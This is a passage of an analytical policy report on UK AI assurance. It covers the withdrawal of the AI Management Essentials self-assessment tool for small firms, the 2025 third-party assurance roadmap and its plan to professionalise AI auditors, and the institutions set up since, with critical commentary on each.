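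The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and had 16 questions. DSIT analysed 65 responses, 61 from the online survey and four sent by email. DSIT's summary, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), reports favourable views on nearly every point. The "vast majority" of respondents found the tool valuable and its structure sensible, and an "overwhelming majority" liked the decision tree. An "overwhelming majority" also agreed that a procurement requirement would encourage good practice.

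Respondents complained about technical terms, subjective questions, and questions about bought-in systems that only a vendor could answer. Many wanted separate routes through the questionnaire, depending on a firm's size and whether it builds AI or only uses it. Views on the burden for SMEs were mixed. Most respondents accepted that a procurement requirement could harm competition by burdening small suppliers more. Some wanted the answers to be audited.

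DSIT gave no numbers for "majority" and "some", and did not report how many of the 65 were small firms. A single response could also represent many people's views, as with the one from the law firm Cripps, which drew on 49 participants, including large companies and SMEs. The summary is good evidence that respondents liked the idea, but weak evidence that small firms would have used the tool.

The published responses show more disagreement. *BCS’ Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six BCS members, who disagreed with each other. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, gave a short assessment in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*.

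| Respondent | Too burdensome for SMEs? | Would a procurement rule harm competition? |
|---|---|---|
| ICAEW | Yes, as drafted | Yes |
| BCS members (Penketh) | Divided | Divided |
| CIPL | No, apart from a few questions | Avoidable, with lighter rules for low-risk systems |
| Responsible AI UK | No | No |
| CIPD | Found it clear and easy to understand | SMEs would need more support |

Of these five responses, ICAEW's deserves the most weight on how burdensome the tool was, because only it reported what happened when SMEs tried the draft. The SMEs found it difficult and unrealistic to complete and doubted that the benefits would justify the effort, though a couple that had never thought of having an AI policy now meant to consider one. ICAEW did not say how many firms took part. Many small firms do not know whether the software they buy contains AI. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology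 officer or an AI ethics officer might help with the answers, but small businesses rarely have either. ICAEW expected them to need consultants. It had something to gain from this because, as it pointed out, its own members advise businesses.

The BCS members disagreed along similar lines. Two of them, a security consultant and a professor, thought the tool was manageable. Luke Farley, who runs an AI consultancy, feared that small business leaders would expect help with AI and find a compliance list instead. Gill Ringland said that the chief executive of a small firm often also runs technology and personnel, and would give the questionnaire low priority.

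Respondents also wanted the tool to be simpler and to cover more. CIPL asked for questions on accuracy and human oversight, Responsible AI UK asked for a section on accountability, and one BCS member asked for a section on the benefits of AI. Separate routes for buyers and developers could have eased this conflict, since buyers would not have had to read the questions for developers.

Procurement posed a harder problem. ICAEW observed that AIME required no evidence, so a supplier could tick "yes" throughout without having the processes, and suggested that certification might work better. Alan Brown, the professor in the BCS group, warned that suppliers could give superficial answers unless the officials reading them had the expertise to notice. But his colleague Steve Sands thought that requiring ISO/IEC 42001 would be much more onerous. A questionnaire easy enough for a small supplier gives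 a government buyer little to rely on, and each check that makes it more reliable adds work. CIPL proposed accepting certificates under other recognised frameworks in place of AIME, which would help the suppliers that already have one, probably the larger ones.

### The withdrawal

The UK Government's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) is dated December 2025 on its cover, but it appeared on the consultation page, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, on 6 February 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed. DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME and therefore not require it in procurement. Future guidance would cover only the foundations of AI governance and be aimed at SMEs that deploy AI. DSIT also promised to explore templates and online tools.

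DSIT gave two reasons for dropping AIME. It was too broad, because the same questions were meant to suit organisations of every size and role. There was also already other support for firms adopting AI, such as BridgeAI, a programme run by the innovation agency Innovate UK.

The first reason reflects a real complaint, but it better supports revising AIME than dropping it. Respondents who found AIME too broad proposed separate routes, and DSIT's planned decision tree was well suited to providing them. ICAEW had suggested the opening question, on whether the firm uses third-party tools. DSIT's original plan also included the practical recommendations that respondents said were missing. The new audience was similar to that of the draft, which was "primarily intended for SMEs and start-ups".

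In DSIT's defence, a version for buyers alone would have lost most of the section on data and, as CIPL noted, all of the section on communication with third parties. The result might have been closer to a new document than a revision. Suppliers' answers were also hard to check, which was a good reason not to use AIME in procurement, although DSIT did not base its decision on this. Respondents had suggested ways to reduce the harm to competition, such as exempting small contracts from some requirements or phasing in the rule, but nobody had a cheap way to verify a self-assessment.

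The break-up of DSIT's assurance unit, in the month the consultation closed, may also have contributed. It could help explain the long wait for a response, but the response does not mention it.

The second reason is weaker. BridgeAI helps firms adopt AI, which is a different task from governing it. Under the plans in DSIT's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), British AI companies and their business customers can apply together for grants from a £100 million fund to test AI tools in live operation. A grant might help the 40-person firm get a screening system, but it would not help the firm work out what to ask the vendor about bias.

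### The missing replacement

By early December 2026 there was no sign of the promised guidance. In its June paper, DSIT announced a consortium to write guidance for the assurance sector, but no governance tool for small firms. On 1 December the government launched a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms to offer small businesses training and cheaper software, including AI tools (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses save*, 2026). The free government support announced alongside it is for cyber security.

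Small firms still want something like AIME. In July 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses called for a government-backed certification scheme named "Responsible AI Essentials", according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*. The federation had found that 92% of small firms have concerns about AI, such as data security, copyright and liability. *AI Essentials* (2026), an article by the cyber security company CyberSmart, describes the proposed scheme as self-assessment with an independent audit. The audit would supply the check that AIME lacked, but it would also add to the cost. The federation's research found that only 3% of small businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate in 2025, partly because of the cost and time required.

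The federation also wants AI providers to publish standardised model cards, which would show customers how a provider uses their data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. As described, these cards would not show the 40-person firm what data the vendor used to train its screening system, so question 7.2 would be no easier to answer. Others have started to offer help. In November 2026 Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) announced a free scheme to help businesses manage AI risks.

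## What did the 2025 roadmap choose, and what has been done since?

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025, while companies were still waiting to hear what would become of AIME. AIME was a self-assessment, whereas the roadmap is about the outside assessors that companies might hire and how customers can judge their quality. DSIT chose to start by trying to make AI assurance a profession, with a code of ethics, defined skills and, later, certification or registration of individuals.

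### Four barriers

DSIT identified four barriers to a trustworthy market: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. Customers could not judge the quality of the services on offer. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited body issued them, so customers had as much trouble judging a certificate as judging an assurer. Assurance firms, especially small ones, struggled to find staff who knew machine learning, law and AI governance. Their clients often withheld information to protect trade secrets, because they did not appreciate the risks of their systems, or because they feared handing over more than the assurer needed. Testing methods lagged behind the systems, partly because developers and assurers had few places to work together on those methods.

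An employer could meet all four problems in a single audit. It hires an auditor for its CV tool without knowing whether the auditor is any good. The auditor has a capable data scientist but nobody who knows discrimination law. The vendor won't release its training data. The vendor has also rebuilt the tool on a large language model, which may give a different answer each time it reads the same CV, and the auditor's usual tests assume that the answer stays the same.

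### People, methods or firms

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality:

| Model | What the check covers | Who checks | What the CV tool's auditor could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person's knowledge, skills and conduct | Accredited trainers for a certificate, an industry authority for registration | A personal certificate or an entry on a register |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | A certifier (DSIT did not name one) | A quality mark for the way the firm audits for bias |
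| Accreditation | An organisation's competence to certify, test or inspect | UKAS | UKAS accreditation for a particular kind of test |

The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products, so the CV tool itself would not get a certificate under any of the three models. DSIT's focus groups had liked product certificates.

DSIT put professionalisation first mainly because the other two models depend on technical standards that were still new or missing. Certifying a method also takes time and money. DSIT cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. AI assurers often combine several methods to suit the client, which makes it hard to define what a certificate would cover. A certificate could also discourage changes to a method that needs them,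 or give the false impression that experts agree on it.

Accreditation had begun only on a small scale. In September 2025 UKAS was piloting it for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. DSIT thought general requirements would be difficult to write because firms' services differ so much, and UKAS's rule on conflicts of interest already excluded firms that sell advice.

DSIT suggested that a profession could start with a certificate for one specialism, AI auditing, which is a relatively mature part of the market. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence and recognises specialisms within it. As evidence of demand, DSIT cited a call from BCS for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and certificates for data scientists from an alliance of professional bodies.

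This reasoning is only partly convincing. A trained person can adapt to a new kind of system more easily than a certified method can. But examiners have to know what good work looks like, so a profession needs some of the agreement that the standards lack. DSIT partly conceded this when it wrote that a regulated industry body might be premature, and it limited the first year to preparation. It had also reversed CDEI's 2021 sequence, which put the accreditation of narrow services first.

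### What an auditor needs to know

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out which skills AI auditors need. They concluded that every auditor must understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the relevant sector. Every auditor must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

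There was no clear way to learn this mix of skills. Assurance firms trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. Britain's occupational standards, which describe the skills for particular jobs, listed the right skills but did not mention AI audit or explain how to combine them. Courses in cyber security, data science, internal audit and AI governance each covered some of these skills.

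In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reached a similar view from interviews with 15 practitioners and experts. The paper, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, appeared in July 2025. That was two months before the roadmap, so it covers the idea of a profession, not DSIT's version. The interviewees named technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management as the core skills, but they doubted that one person could have all three in depth and preferred teams of specialists.

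This is awkward for a policy that starts with individual auditors. The employer could learn from a register that one auditor is a good statistician and another knows employment law, but not whether the firm will send both or whether they can work together. Accrediting the whole firm would suit this problem better. Groves and colleagues proposed separate certification tracks for technical testing, risk management and law, which would at least let a customer see which specialist was missing.

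### What an auditor needs to see

DSIT listed five kinds of information that an assurer may need: the system's intended use and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating the system, and documents on how the company manages it. Depending on the assurance service, the access needed ranges from relevant documents only to "white box" access to the system's inner workings.

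With only documents, an auditor of the CV tool could check that the vendor has a procedure for finding bias, but not whether the procedure works. An auditor who could also submit matched pairs of CVs and see the scores could measure the difference between groups. To find out why the scores differ, the auditor would probably need the training data or the model itself. A company that buys the cheapest kind of check and advertises it as "independent assurance" may lead customers to think it bought the most thorough kind.

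DSIT discussed three remedies. One was secure enclaves, which AISI had already piloted. Another was standards such as IEEE 7001, which DSIT described as requiring all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. That overstates it, because a standard from an engineers' association is not binding until a law or contract adopts it. DSIT chose the mildest remedy, which was to map what each service needs and then produce best practice guidelines. It promised to explore "levers" for putting the guidelines into effect, but did not name any.

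### Reception

The organisations that commented on the roadmap mostly welcomed it, and several had a stake in it. BCS announced that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap", and DSIT later chose BCS to lead the work. BCS knows how to run a professional register, but its enthusiasm is weak evidence that employers want one.

ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) was also favourable. Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of tech policy, liked the emphasis on assurers' independence, competence and ethics, but thought that how they carry out the work mattered equally. Accountants already have ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance beyond financial audits, and Mallowah thought it debatable whether this is sufficient for AI. If it is, the lack of standards is less serious than DSIT supposed, at least for planning and reporting on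 an engagement, though the standard would not settle how much bias is acceptable.

techUK became a partner in carrying out the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes practitioners as largely piecing the profession together themselves, without agreed skills, clear careers or a professional body. It also reports growing demand from investors, insurers and procurement teams.

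Nearly all the people interviewed for *Going pro?* favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell which. Experienced auditors may see no need for a certificate, and Groves and colleagues noted that holding one could then become a mark of inexperience.

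### Can skilled people make up for what is missing?

DSIT planned for the consortium to develop skills, ethics and information requirements together. Certification of methods and accreditation of firms could follow once standards had matured. This sequence was DSIT's main answer to the possible objection that trained individuals cannot secure quality without standards to apply, access to the system or legal backing.

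This is a reasonable answer on standards, because a poor standard may be little better than none. Interviewees in *Going pro?* criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for requiring that a process exist but not that it work well. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount. Several interviewees also criticised New York's bias audit law, which prescribes a single measure of bias and does not cover accuracy. A tool that rejects good candidates of every group at the same rate could do well on that measure, and it takes a competent auditor to notice what the standard leaves out.

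But even a skilled auditor can't measure the bias of a tool that the vendor won't let anyone test. A code of ethics could require the auditor to refuse to sign in such a case, but if both the code and the audit are voluntary, the vendor can hire a less scrupulous auditor or skip the audit. Accountants are in a stronger position because the law obliges large companies to be audited by a registered auditor.

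Many assurers are also under pressure because the companies they check pay them. Groves and colleagues reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, so many of the firms that DSIT calls third-party are second-party by their definition. The paper recommends a strong professional culture but warns that it may weaken when clients want quick results. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against assurers who break the rules.

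The roadmap contains no general duty to buy assurance or to open systems to assurers. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government's position is to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Existing regulators therefore decide what an employer must prove about a CV tool. BCS now leads the voluntary scheme, but its policy recommendations go further and include compulsory registration for AI practitioners and independent audit of organisations that use AI.

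*Going pro?* offers the car seat belt as an example of what the market can do. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and published evidence that it worked, and other manufacturers followed. But Britain made manufacturers fit belts from 1965 and made drivers wear them from 1983. The example supports using voluntary innovation to introduce a safety measure and legal duties to complete its adoption. Volvo also had crash tests to show that its belt saved lives. AI assurance has little comparable evidence. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found only limited evidence on whether current approaches work.

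### The consortium

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the government has convened it for an initial period of one year. Its chair is Emma McGuigan, a fellow of BCS, and the vice-chair is the chief executive of BCS, Sharron Gunn. The other founding members are:

- UKAS
- the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body
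- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute, the professional body for quality managers
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall

Standards and professional bodies are well represented in the core group, but few of its members sell AI audits. BSI does, through a service that tests algorithms and datasets. Other companies can contribute through an advisory group led by techUK. ICAEW, whose members have the longest experience of independent assurance, is not a founding member.

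BCS's description of the consortium, published on its website, divides the work into five streams:

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assurers need |
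| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt, and on making British skills and professional standards work abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper, with recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

This goes beyond the roadmap. DSIT had given the consortium three tasks for its first year, which roughly match the first three streams, and had left registration until after the groundwork. BCS now plans to design the registration process in the same year as the code that registered members would follow. In the fifth stream, the consortium also has to consider whether the profession should use certification or registration, so it may design a register before deciding whether a register is the right choice.

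techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a meeting on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs as "underway". No drafts had appeared publicly by early December. The consortium's year runs until about June 2027, so it is not late, but the people who would have to follow the code have had no draft to comment on.

### The fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

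DSIT promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The roadmap set the money aside for new ways to assure highly capable AI. The ministerial statement from the same day, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), also directed the money to the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

The first large award that followed went directly to NPL, without an open competition. A procurement notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), announced on 7 January 2026 that NPL would set up a centre of that name. DSIT justified the direct award by saying that there was no competition for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative. It signed the contract on 21 January. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. The Centre is meant to speed up the creation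 of tests for AI systems, research good practice, help companies develop and validate assurance products, and share knowledge.

The £11 million fund seems too small to cover both the contract and a substantial open round. NPL called the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver the fund's objectives, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the Centre's creation as part of the £11 million. If the contract came out of that sum, £500,000 would remain, or nothing if DSIT had to pay the VAT. For comparison, DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2024 split just over £500,000 among four teams.

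The government, however, listed the £11 million fund and the Centre as separate actions in a parliamentary answer of March 2026 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the fund as an £11 million initiative in July. The announcement for techUK's September meeting listed a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the spring round had not taken place. There is no clear sign that an open round has happened since. The most likely explanation is that most of the money went to the Centre. If so, a start-up with a new way to test CV tools would now have to work through NPL instead of competing for its own grant.

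NPL is a sensible choice for part of the task. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the Centre will work on defining what a test measures, stating how uncertain the result is, and making results repeatable and comparable. Two auditors who examined the same CV tool could then report the gap between groups in the same way, with a margin of error. CDEI asked for common measurements of this kind in 2021, and a profession will need them. But the contract's targets are modest. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total, and NPL could meet them without any new test coming into use.

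### After DSIT

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT six weeks after the consortium's launch. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published the next day, assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office; science and innovation to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; and most digital policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It does not mention AI assurance.

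BCS did not know where the consortium belonged either and was awaiting official confirmation, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. On 3 August the Commons committee for science, innovation and technology wrote to three secretaries of state about the changes. It wanted to know where DSIT's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

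The Cabinet Office is the most likely home for the consortium, because it is now responsible for AI strategy. But the contract with NPL could just as well have moved to the business department, as science did. Narayan, now minister of state for AI, has responsibilities in both departments, which offers some continuity. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop sees this split as a weakness and expects coordination to become harder. techUK's announcement for its September meeting still named DSIT as the consortium's supporter.
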